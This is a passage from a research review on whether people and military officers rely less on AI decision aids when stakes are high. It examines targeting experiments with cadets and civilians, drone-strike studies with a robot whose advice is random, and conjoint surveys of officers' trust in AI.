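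**Moral choices.** Many people think a machine should not make life-and-death decisions, even when it decides well. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, tested this with a drone strike on a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb of Baghdad. Either a colonel or an autonomous computer system decided to fire. When the missile missed the terrorist and killed four children, participants rated how permissible it was for the colonel or the computer to make such a decision. The colonel's rating was 2.97 out of five and the computer's was 1.69. In some versions of a further experiment, the strike killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders. People then rated both decision-makers higher, but the gap between them did not narrow significantly.

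Bigman and Gray attribute much of the gap in permissibility to the belief that machines cannot feel or fully think. Participants credited the computer with some ability to reason but almost no ability to feel, and these ratings statistically explained most of the gap. Dietvorst and Bartels offer another explanation, that people expect an algorithm to weigh only consequences and object when they think a choice should also respect moral rules.

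People object much less to a decision aid, which only gives advice, than to a machine that makes the decision. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide on a risky operation that could save a child from paralysis or kill him. Four chose the computer, 32 the doctor alone and 64 the doctor with advice from the computer. In another version, people had to choose between the doctor and the computer. When both succeeded 75 per cent of the time, 7 per cent chose the computer. When the computer's success rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's was still 75, the share rose to 72 per cent.

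This preference depended on seeing the two records side by side. When other participants each rated only one decision-maker, after reading that doctors succeed 75 per cent of the time on average, a computer with a 95 per cent success rate did not score significantly higher than one with 75 per cent. This matters for an officer who knows an aid's test results but has never seen equivalent figures for the staff. However, all of Bigman and Gray's scenarios involved serious harm or the loss of liberty, with no trivial decisions for comparison, so their results show that people resist machines in grave moral choices but not that the gravity causes the resistance.

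**Intolerance of machine error.** People may hold machines to a stricter standard than they hold colleagues. Psychologists call the belief that a machine should work flawlessly the perfect automation schema. According to *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, someone with this belief sees any machine error as a sign of basic inadequacy but blames a person's error on circumstances. A representative survey of 3,086 people in Germany, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism* (2021), found that most underestimated how often such algorithms are wrong, and that people were willing to accept even fewer errors than they expected. People with such expectations are bound to be disappointed, and they might find a more serious error harder to forgive.

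Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) proposed a different mechanism, which *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) describes as reduced sensitivity to larger errors. Suppose an algorithm predicts where a missile will land and is always wrong by 10 kilometres. A human analyst is exactly right half the time and wrong by 24 kilometres the other half, for an average error of 12. If a person's displeasure grows with the square root of the error, it averages about 3.2 for the algorithm and 2.4 for the analyst, so the person prefers the analyst, accepting a larger average error for a chance at an exact answer.

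Higher stakes could strengthen that wish, for example when only an exact location would allow an evacuation in time. But this can't explain the German results. Each choice there could only succeed or fail, so people couldn't have reacted differently to large and small errors.

**Preference for harm by omission.** People tend to judge harm they cause by acting more severely than equal or greater harm they allow by doing nothing. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ritov and Baron described a disease that would kill ten in 10,000 children. Many participants would not accept a vaccine that could itself cause deaths, even if it would kill fewer than ten in 10,000. An officer with the same preference might ignore an aid that recommends a strike but readily follow one that recommends holding fire, and this difference should grow with the number of lives involved.

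This preference should make the officer as reluctant to follow a human analyst who recommends a strike as to follow an AI that recommends one. It also doesn't explain the German results, because the students had to choose between two advisers and neither choice amounted to doing nothing.

### What makes people rely on machines more in a serious situation?

**People are more willing to accept an algorithm's answer if they doubt their own.** In the experiment by Logg and colleagues in which most people preferred a model's estimate to their own, participants rated their confidence at 2.9 in themselves and 3.7 in the model. The national security professionals behaved very differently on forecasts closer to their own field. So the effect of a crisis may depend on whether the decision-maker has handled something similar before. An unfamiliar emergency could make even an experienced officer doubt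 their own judgment.

People also rate accuracy as more important in high-stakes settings, and some rely too heavily on algorithms there, according to evidence cited in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024). The paper therefore predicted that higher stakes would increase demand for both human judgement and more complex models. If people care more about accuracy as the stakes rise, those who think the machine is more accurate than people would rely on it more, and those who doubt its accuracy would rely on it less. A group could then become more divided even if its average reliance stayed the same.

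People with too much to do are less able to check a machine's output. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system in a simulated cockpit. When that was their only job, they noticed nearly all of its failures. When they also had to steer and manage fuel, they missed many of them, especially if the system's reliability had been constant. A harder task can also make people rely more on an algorithm, even without a second task. In *Humans Rely More on Algorithms than Social Influence as a Task Becomes More Difficult* (2021), Bogert, Schecter and Watson asked people to estimate the size of crowds in photographs. As the pictures got harder, participants shifted more towards advice from an algorithm than towards advice from other people.

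Neither experiment raised the stakes, but heavy workloads and poor information often accompany grave military decisions.

Blame can also make people more willing to use an algorithm, if they expect it to take some of the blame for them. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi studied how consumers react when an algorithm's mistake harms a company's reputation. They report in the American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021) that people forgive algorithms more readily than humans. This is compatible with the finding that people find algorithmic errors less acceptable than human ones, if people dislike a machine's error more but see less point in blaming anyone for it. Renier and colleagues' participants reacted this way.

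Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi advise companies not to publicise human supervision of an algorithm after an algorithm's error, even though such supervision may help fix it. Publicising supervision by other technology, however, makes consumers less negative. With a decision aid, everyone knows that a human always makes the final decision, so blaming the algorithm should work less well for an officer who approved a strike than for a company whose software acted alone.

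*Blame the Machine* directly tested whether people use algorithms to distance themselves from unpleasant decisions. It asked 288 highly educated people in Germany to decide on either promotions or dismissals, with the option of delegating to an algorithm. Participants were somewhat more inclined to delegate dismissals. The effect depended heavily on whether they could try the algorithm first and on how much they trusted machine and human forecasts, and aversion to the algorithm outweighed the wish to avoid blame. Dismissing someone is very different from authorising an attack, so these results may not apply to military decisions.

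### How strong is the case that high stakes cause aversion?

Reviews that pool many experiments find that aversion to AI is modest on average and depends heavily on context. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from more than 76,000 people and found that responses to AI were on average 0.21 standard deviations less favourable than responses to the alternative. If one picked a random person from each group, the person not assigned AI would give the more favourable response about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference between the groups. The difference varied in size with the label given to the AI and the field of use.

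Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation*, pooled 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. Coders rated each setting on whether people see AI as more capable than humans at the task and whether the task calls for a personal approach. According to MIT Sloan, people favoured AI when they thought it more capable and the task did not need to be personal. Neither rating measures stakes. Medical diagnosis and missile warning both have high stakes, but patients may want a personal approach to diagnosis, which missile warning does not need.

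The pooled evidence that comes closest to testing stakes suggests that they matter. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* summarises a meta-analysis in which people who had to decide whether to follow advice preferred human advice, while those who only evaluated it saw AI advice as equally valid. People were also more receptive to AI advice in distant or low-stakes situations. However, the summary groups low stakes with psychological distance, and a decision can be both distant and high-stakes, such as ordering a drone strike from another continent.

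Some individual experiments find no aversion to algorithms. Antoniou asked people to judge whether answers to economic questions were correct, telling them that the answers came either from human economists or from AI chatbots, and found that they did not favour the human answers. Antoniou also notes that people may be averse to algorithms because they believe algorithms are less able, or because they dislike using them whatever their ability. Information about accuracy should reduce the belief but not the dislike. The German students all knew the success rates, so those who chose the human in the grave scenarios either disliked using an algorithm or did not really believe the figures.

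A precision-weighted average of the two German experiments gives a rough estimate that serious consequences increased the share of participants choosing the human by about 16 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 6 to 26). That is a sizeable effect if it is real, but the students all came from one university, the same research group ran both experiments, and the more tightly controlled experiment gave the weaker result. The participants themselves also had no more to lose in either experiment when the stakes were described as higher.

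The claim that people rely less on algorithms when more is at stake is therefore plausible but not well established. There is good evidence that people object to machines making life-and-death decisions on their own, and suggestive evidence that some people choose a less reliable human adviser when a decision is described as more serious. There is much less evidence that people already using an aid follow it less as the real danger grows, and the people in the smoke-filled corridor did the reverse. Most of the proposed causes also depend on something other than stakes, such as who will be blamed, whether the machine has just made a mistake, or whether it recommends acting or waiting.

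Even if the German estimate is right, it describes a minority. In the grave scenarios, about half the students in the first experiment and more than two-thirds in the second still chose the algorithm. A similar shift among officers would make reliance on decision aids inconsistent, because more officers would turn down advice that their colleagues accepted, but it would not make an armed force reject the aids.

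## Do people follow or reject AI advice in targeting experiments?

The students in the two German experiments chose an adviser before seeing any advice. Targeting experiments usually come closer to an officer's job. Participants first decide for themselves whether something is hostile, then see an AI's recommendation, and then keep or change their answer. The results vary widely. West Point cadets rarely changed their answers, while people in a simulated drone war switched to a robot's answer in about two-thirds of disagreements, even though its advice was random.

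### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a task of this kind to 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Russia and China. The West Point cadets later did the same task, which had five steps:

1. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail.
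2. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit, and found out after each one whether they had been right.
3. They identified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. The last five were harder.
4. After each answer, a "team member" recommended friendly or enemy. This was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained.
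5. Participants kept their answer or changed it. In about one round in nine they got no recommendation, and their first answer stood.

The experiment randomly varied who gave the advice, how well tested the adviser was, and whether the advice was right. Half of all recommendations were therefore wrong, including half of those from well-tested advisers.

Advice like this contradicts people in about half of all rounds, however skilled they are. For example, someone who is right 80 per cent of the time disagrees with it in 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 50 per cent of rounds. Few people change an answer that the advice confirms, so a switching rate of 25 per cent means that people switched in about half of the disagreements.

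Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted switching rate after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25 per cent as background increased, and then fell to 16 per cent for people with the most. They compare this curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They interpret the results to mean that novices lean slightly towards algorithm aversion, people with a little knowledge lean towards automation bias, and the best informed rely on AI about as much as they should.

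A switching rate can't establish that by itself, because it counts a change from wrong to right the same as a change from right to wrong. The ideal rate is also unclear. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, little better than guessing, so the average person had little to gain or lose by following advice that was no better than a coin toss. Someone with a perfect practice score would have done best to ignore it.

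Better evidence comes from participants who scored below 60 per cent during practice. When AI advice led them to change an answer, the change was for the better about half the time for those with the least AI background and nearly 70 per cent of the time for those with the most. So people who know more about AI may be better at choosing when to follow its advice. But few participants scored near the top of the AI background scale. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 out of 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

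People's skill at the task mattered about as much as their background in AI. Those who got every practice round wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all of them right. People also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

People had no general preference for human advice. They followed a well-tested human more often than a well-tested algorithm, but they followed the algorithm more often when both were still being tested. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may think even an unfinished algorithm is better than a half-trained analyst.

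### Cadets and civilians

To find out whether future officers behave differently, Kahn and colleagues compared their 236 West Point cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. They had reasons to expect either result. Officers who must decide quickly might defer to a machine more than civilians do, but their education might also make them more careful. The main comparison uses only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer for themselves:

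| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the rounds analysed, including those in which the AI was right. The predicted rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent come from a regression that covers only rounds with wrong advice. Those rounds should be about half of the total, or roughly 258 for the cadets and 796 for the civilians. The 20 and 143 errors are 7.8 and 18.0 per cent of those rounds, close to the regression's estimates. Both pairs of figures therefore show that wrong advice misled cadets less than half as often as civilians.

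The true gap may be wider. Wrong advice can only mislead people whose first answer was right, and the cadets probably gave more correct first answers, since they did much better in practice.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are much harder to interpret, because they apparently include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. Otherwise, cadets would have rejected correct advice an implausible 89 per cent of the time (229 of about 258 rounds). Cadets probably had more of these matching rounds than civilians did, so they may have actually rejected correct advice fewer times, even though the two groups' totals are similar. Kahn and colleagues do not report how often correct advice contradicted the first answer, which is needed for a fair comparison.

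The same problem affects their finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups.

Kahn and colleagues also report two different sets of switching rates and do not explain the difference. The rates are 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians in their summary tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in their text. Cadets switched a little over half as often as civilians in both sets, so the comparison between groups is more certain than the absolute rates.

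By the figures in the text, cadets changed their answer in 6.5 per cent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 per cent of rounds with a human analyst's advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. For civilians the rates were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. The cadets seem to have been reluctant to change an answer at all. If they had been rejecting advice because it came from a machine, they should have followed the human analyst more often. An armed force that replaced the software with a human analyst would probably see much the same behaviour.

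Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had extensive testing and training, but in only 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested. Civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Officers should generally give more weight to a well-tested aid, but doing so did not help the cadets in this experiment, because the well-tested advisers were wrong as often as the others.

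Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate active distrust of the AI from general confidence in a first answer. The cadets had good grounds for such confidence, because they had just learned that they were right about three-quarters of the time and had no equivalent figure for the AI. A cadet who is right 77 per cent of the time, and suspects that the AI is right less often, should usually keep the first answer. Their refusals are therefore not algorithm aversion in the strict sense, which means rejecting advice despite good evidence that following it would give better results.

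It is also unclear why the AI misled cadets less often than civilians. Kahn and colleagues tentatively credit the cadets' education and exposure to AI, but in the regression neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were mostly men, all attended one American academy, and took the survey in 2025. The civilians were mostly women, came from nine countries, and took it in 2022, largely before chatbots became popular.

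The title of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the study's findings, because the researchers did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

### Drone strikes with a robot that guesses

People deferred far more in the two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first, 135 students played the operator of an armed drone. On each of 12 flights, they saw eight aerial photographs, one at a time, for 0.65 seconds each. Each photograph was marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had shown enemies and say how confident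 they were.

A humanoid robot then gave its opinion. It had introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the decisions were theirs. It could not process the images, and simply disagreed with the participant on half of the flights. Participants identified the target again, heard the robot's reaction, and decided whether to fire a missile, without ever finding out whether they had been right.

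To make the stakes feel real, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. They also explained that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe option.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and 61.9 per cent of the time they fired at a target they had first called civilian or spared one they had first called an enemy. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their identification.

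Participants' first identifications were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but after the robot disagreed, only 53.8 per cent of their final identifications were right. If they had always switched to the robot's answer, they would have been right in about 28 per cent of those cases, so they retained some judgement. They were also more likely to switch when their first answer had been wrong. Accuracy hardly changed when the robot agreed. Over all 12 flights, the random advice therefore reduced accuracy from 72 per cent to roughly 63 per cent.

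The second experiment used the same task online with 423 American adults, and the results were worse. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 67.3 per cent of their identifications and 66.7 per cent of their decisions to kill. Their accuracy fell from 65.0 per cent to 41.3 per cent after it disagreed.

Holbrook and colleagues also varied how human the robot seemed, but this made little difference to how often participants deferred to it. They deferred 67.9 per cent of the time to an animated humanoid and 65.1 per cent of the time to a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box. In the first experiment, it had made no difference whether the robot was physically in the room or projected on a screen.

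Participants' disagreements with the robot were only weak evidence that it was guessing, especially for those who didn't know their own accuracy. If a participant were right 72 per cent of the time and a good robot 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, they would disagree on 0.72 × 0.1 + 0.28 × 0.9 = 32 per cent of flights, or about four out of 12. The actual robot disagreed on six. In the online experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of five on average and their own at 2.9.

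Deferring made sense given those beliefs, but participants were mistaken to think so highly of a robot whose accuracy they had no way of knowing. Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so a confident stranger might have swayed them just as much.

### Cadets and officers in a drone task

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. The participants also played drone operators, but they read a description of each situation instead of having to identify something from a picture. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. In a third group, an attack would kill enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding back might endanger allied troops. Participants had either 15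 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI's recommendation, and then saw an image of the outcome.

Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the clearly justified cases, 2 per cent of the clearly wrong ones and 60 per cent of the dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues report that neither the AI nor the deadline affected how often participants attacked, although they had expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI and so change their decisions.

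Participants may still have followed the AI's advice. If it recommended attacking in some dilemmas and holding back in others, people could follow every recommendation and still attack about as often as before. Measuring reliance would require comparing each decision with the advice that preceded it.

Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had the AI's help. On a scale from −100 to 100, they averaged 69 with the AI and 75 when they decided alone. The four-second deadline reduced the rating by between two and three points. These changes are small, but they suggest that an AI aid can make officers feel less responsible for a decision even when it leaves the decision to them.

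*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint on a similar drone task, comes closer to measuring reliance. The cadets and officers sometimes received AI advice that was obviously wrong. They followed wrong and morally questionable recommendations more often when they had the AI's help, and tighter deadlines did not make this worse. Military training therefore does not reliably stop people from following bad advice. Participants also felt less responsible when working with the AI, especially under severe time pressure, but they seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when its recommendation was wrong.

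### Why do the results differ so much?

Part of the difference comes from how researchers count. Horowitz and Kahn, like Kahn and colleagues, divide the number of changed answers by all rounds with advice, while Holbrook and colleagues divide by the disagreements alone. Doubling the switching rates from the aircraft task puts them on roughly the same scale:

| Participants and task | Gave way when the adviser disagreed |
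|---|---|
| West Point cadets, aircraft | 13–28% |
| Adults in nine countries, aircraft | 32–50% |
| Students, drone strikes | 58% |
| Online adults, drone strikes | 67% |

The range for cadets reflects two switching rates that have not been reconciled, and the higher rate combines human and AI advice. The range for the nine countries reflects participants' background in AI. The groups still differ after adjustment for this background, but members of the public with some knowledge of AI behaved more like the students in the drone experiment than the published rates suggest.

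Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how well people could check the advice. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare what they saw with a guide to the wings and tail. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol shown for less than a second. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started out much more confident than those who changed it (66 compared with 49 out of 100, in the first experiment). In the aircraft task, people likewise switched more often if they had done badly in practice or if the round was hard.

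An occasional paper from the Australian Army, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, fits this explanation. Participants decided whether to shoot, with or without an AI that analysed images. In fairly simple situations where people trusted their own eyes, the AI did not significantly improve or worsen their choices.

Feedback probably mattered too. Everyone in the aircraft task learned during practice how well they performed, so skilled participants had a reason to trust themselves. Holbrook's participants got no feedback on their accuracy, and the robot agreed with them in their one practice trial, which may have made it seem more competent. None of the researchers ran the same task with and without feedback, so its effect is a guess.

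The studies also tested different people. Cadets deferred less than civilians in the same aircraft task, and Holbrook and colleagues recommend repeating their own experiments with soldiers, police officers and emergency medics. Cadets and officers might well defer less than students did. But cadets who can see a wing tip for themselves can check the advice much more easily than an officer with a blurred thermal image, so the aircraft results are weak evidence of how that officer would behave. In an air-defence post or a targeting cell, people often most need an aid in the cases they can't check by eye.

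### The stakes stayed the same

None of these targeting experiments tests whether people rely less on AI as the stakes rise, because each sets the stakes at one level or mixes different levels without comparing them. Horowitz and Kahn start from a claim in earlier research that people become more cautious about algorithms when more depends on a decision, but everyone in their experiment identified the same aircraft with the same hypothetical consequences.

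Comparing across experiments is a poor way to tell whether grave decisions increase reliance on AI. The participants who had just seen pictures of civilians and of a drone strike's destruction deferred to AI the most, but they also had the hardest answers to check and did not know how well they were doing.

One result from both drone experiments does concern the size of the losses. Participants were less likely to reverse their identification when they had first called the target a civilian, which would have meant supporting a strike, than when they had first called it an enemy. People should behave this way if they think killing civilians is worse than sparing an enemy. It isn't aversion to machines, and they would presumably be just as cautious with a human adviser.

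The supplement to *Split-Second Decisions* reports that five military officers assessed 128 situations that differed in the importance of the target, the risk to allied troops and the number of possible civilian casualties, from one to more than 100. The purpose was to identify morally difficult scenarios, but the same information could be used to test directly whether officers follow an AI less often when a hundred civilians are at risk than when one is.

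The aircraft task would also need little change. Researchers could tell some cadets that they were labelling images for a training manual, and others that a missile battery would act on their answers, while keeping the aircraft, deadlines and advice the same. The task already includes a human analyst, so researchers could tell whether any drop in reliance was specific to machines.

One military experiment, by Lyons and Stokes, did vary the danger, although participants chose a convoy route rather than a target. They relied less on the human aide as the risk of attack rose. This suggests that they relied more on the automated map, the opposite of what one would expect from the German experiments. Yet participants reported no difference in how much they intended to rely on either source.

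Pearson, Welk and colleagues, in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, criticised the convoy study for its small sample of 40 and for possible inconsistency in the human's recommendations. They gave a version of the task to 126 students, who had to choose between a route recommended by an intelligence officer on video and one that looked safest on the map. Students who thought the situation riskier trusted the officer more, but their trust in the map did not vary with perceived risk. Overall, the students did not follow either source significantly more often than the other.

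The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Lyons and Stokes varied the risk and measured what people did, while Pearson and colleagues asked people how risky the task had felt and how much they trusted each source. Students who already trusted the officer may have taken the warnings more seriously and therefore felt more at risk, rather than trusting the officer more because they felt at risk.

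The map also complicates the comparison. It marked past bomb attacks and enemy territory, so it probably gave people more information when the routes were more dangerous. If so, participants in the original study may have turned to the map because it had become more useful, rather than because the stakes were higher.

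## Do officers say they trust AI less for graver uses?

Senior American officers say they trust AI slightly less for strikes than for gathering intelligence, and much less if it kills many civilians. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, rating more than 800 scenarios between them, according to an article Lushenko wrote for the Modern War Institute. They were a convenience sample, so their views may not match those of the US military as a whole.

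The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which people rate scenarios whose features vary at random. Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology against an equally powerful opponent. Nine features of the technology varied: its platform, purpose, precision and autonomy, how many civilians it killed, how many soldiers it saved, how much it helped the mission, who, if anyone, regulated it, and which other country had adopted it. One scenario might describe a ground-based system that collects intelligence with maximum precision, saves 20 to 22 soldiers and is unregulated. Officers rated nine such scenarios from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and one point on the original scale equals 0.25.

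Because the features vary independently, the strike and intelligence scenarios have roughly the same mix of precision, casualties and other features. Any difference in average trust between them must therefore come from the purpose or from chance. But some random combinations make little sense, such as a communications relay that kills civilians.

| Feature | Lower trust | Higher trust |
|---|---|---|
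| Purpose | Strikes: about 0.61 | Intelligence collection: 0.68 |
| Precision | Moderate: 0.59 | Maximum: 0.70 |
| Autonomy | Full: 0.59 | Shared between human and machine: 0.68 |
| Regulation | None: about 0.58 | International: 0.67 |
| Contribution to the mission | Medium: about 0.62 | High: 0.67 |
| Civilian deaths | Most: 0.47 | Fewest (0–2): about 0.78 |

The approximate figures come from combining the averages that Lushenko gives with the reported effect of changing each feature.

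The gap between strikes and intelligence collection is 0.07, or 0.28 of a step on the original scale. A gap of that size would result if 28 in 100 officers lowered their rating by one step and the rest kept theirs the same. Systems for protection scored 0.66, but their lead over strike systems is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. On average, officers still trusted strike systems more than they distrusted them.

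Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, more than a lethal purpose lowered it. If the two effects add up, officers would trust a very precise strike system slightly more than a moderately precise intelligence system. One officer wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy from strike systems without a human to hold accountable, which is a demanding standard but one a machine could meet. Under the formula for the decision threshold, someone who must be 95 per cent sure before striking treats a wrong strike as 19 times as bad as wrongly holding fire.

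Officers trusted systems in which humans and machines share control more than either fully autonomous or manually operated ones. They especially disliked full autonomy in strikes. An officer who objects to a machine firing on its own may still accept advice from one.

International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation, and American regulation raised it nearly as much. Lushenko suggests that broad oversight may appeal to officers partly because it spreads accountability when civilians die. Neither the platform nor other countries' use of the technology, including use by China or Russia, made a significant difference to trust.

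### Do lethal purpose and casualties measure the stakes?

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust, which was 0.31 lower in scenarios with the most deaths than in those with the fewest. This is weak evidence that high stakes reduce trust, because the scenarios presented the deaths as results of using the system, and officers may have been responding to its poor performance. Testing the effect of stakes would require keeping the system's error rate the same while changing the harm from each error.

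Stakes also include gains, and officers trusted a system more when it contributed more to the mission. They gave an average trust rating of only 0.58 to systems that saved the fewest soldiers. The officers seem to have weighed benefits against harms. One was willing to accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. If high stakes in themselves put officers off AI, the prospect of saving hundreds of soldiers should have lowered trust too.

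A lethal purpose is a better measure of stakes, since a strike system need not have made any mistakes. But it also raises the moral question of whether a machine should take part in killing. The difference in stakes may be smaller than it looks, because mistaken intelligence can lead to deaths too. The scenarios had no human alternative to compare with the AI either. Officers might trust a newly formed human unit less with strikes than with reconnaissance, in which case the gap of 0.07 would have nothing to do with AI.

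Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but the officers rated a technology the army uses in war, not advice to a leader. Lushenko argues that the officers' attitudes probably carry over from tactics to strategy, and invites researchers who disagree to repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

Lushenko also cites *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025) as a sign that senior British officers judge AI by similar criteria. But Miron and colleagues surveyed 43 serving military personnel and ran nine focus groups on ethical principles for human augmentation, the use of science or technology to push people's physical or mental performance beyond its normal limits. Their results therefore provide little evidence about trust in AI advice.

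### Tactical and strategic uses

A separate experiment at the two war colleges dealt more directly with advice to leaders. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, describes five groups of officers. Four read about AI used for either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth read a version that specified neither the level of decision nor the type of oversight. All the officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five.

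Officers trusted AI least when it made strategic decisions under machine oversight, 18.8 per cent less than in the unspecified version. They trusted it 10.5 per cent less than in that version when humans oversaw the strategic decisions, the arrangement most like a decision aid for national leaders. This smaller drop is less certain, because it was statistically significant when Lushenko compared the groups' averages but not in an estimate of the average change in the probability of trust.

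These results fit the idea that officers trust AI less when the stakes are higher, because more usually depends on a strategic decision than on a tactical one. They fit equally well with the idea that officers doubt AI's ability at strategy. An algorithm can learn to recognise vehicles from millions of images, but it has few wars to learn strategy from, and a strategy's results may take years to appear. Kenneth Payne, a scholar at King's College London, expects "warbots" to be excellent fighters but limited strategists. Lushenko compares the officers' views to this judgement, which is about competence rather than stakes.

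Cadets appear more willing than senior officers to accept errors from AI. In November 2023, Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. As Lushenko told the Modern War Institute, the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly if these contributed most to the mission. A commander and a lieutenant could therefore disagree about whether the same aid is good enough to use. But by Lushenko's account, *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) found that cadets distinguish between AI on the battlefield and in the war room, and do not favour handing decisions over to machines entirely.

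### Support without trust

In the five-group experiment, officers supported AI for tactical decisions under machine oversight significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox" and suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare they would not choose. They may also expect AI to shorten the time between finding and hitting a target, which senior leaders consider essential against a strong opponent.

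The American public shows a similar gap between support for AI and trust in it. *Exploring the artificial intelligence "trust paradox"* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey of 1,008 US adults about AI in driverless cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance and social media moderation. On a scale from 0 to 1, support exceeded trust by about 0.05 in every field. The gap was 0.054 for armed drones and 0.045 for social media, so it hardly depended on whether lives were at risk.

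People also did not trust AI less in the deadlier fields. They trusted armed drones about as much as driverless cars, and they trusted AI to moderate social media no more than either. In a second experiment by Kreps and colleagues, people who read about AI replacing human judgement in social media moderation reported almost 19 per cent less trust than a control group that read only about advances in AI generally. The drops for drones and cars were smaller. Attitudes to social media companies and censorship may explain this result, but it is hard to reconcile with a general rule that people distrust AI more as the stakes rise.

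People can rationally support a system they do not trust. A commander who expects a mine-clearing robot to miss one mine in ten may still want to buy it, because the alternative is to send soldiers. Support depends on how a system compares with the alternatives, but people asked whether they trust it may judge it on its own. *Military and Public Attitudes for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (2026), the Australian National University's announcement of a talk by Lushenko, likewise attributes support despite limited trust partly to the benefits people expect.

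An armed force could therefore adopt an aid with its officers' approval and find that they are reluctant to follow it.

### Choosing an aircraft for troops under fire

The clearest case of a military preference that shifts with danger comes from a study of drones. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) discusses the pair's survey of about 450 American attack controllers and fires observers, who help direct air strikes from the ground. From 2014 to early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider asked them whether they would prefer a manned or an unmanned aircraft in various situations. In a 2019 article on the research, the pair found that the preference depended on operational risk, and that these specialists favoured manned aircraft when ground troops were under fire.

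The drones also had human pilots, who flew them remotely. Respondents were not choosing between a person's judgement and an algorithm's, so their preference cannot be algorithm aversion. It suggests that people in danger may want the person helping them to be physically present, which no software could offer.

The controllers may also have had a practical reason. According to a reply from CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, drone pilots saw the battlefield through a "soda straw", with sharp video of a small area but little view of its surroundings. A pilot in a cockpit could see more of a confused fight, in which a mistake might kill friendly troops. If so, the controllers were sensible to prefer manned aircraft when troops were under fire.

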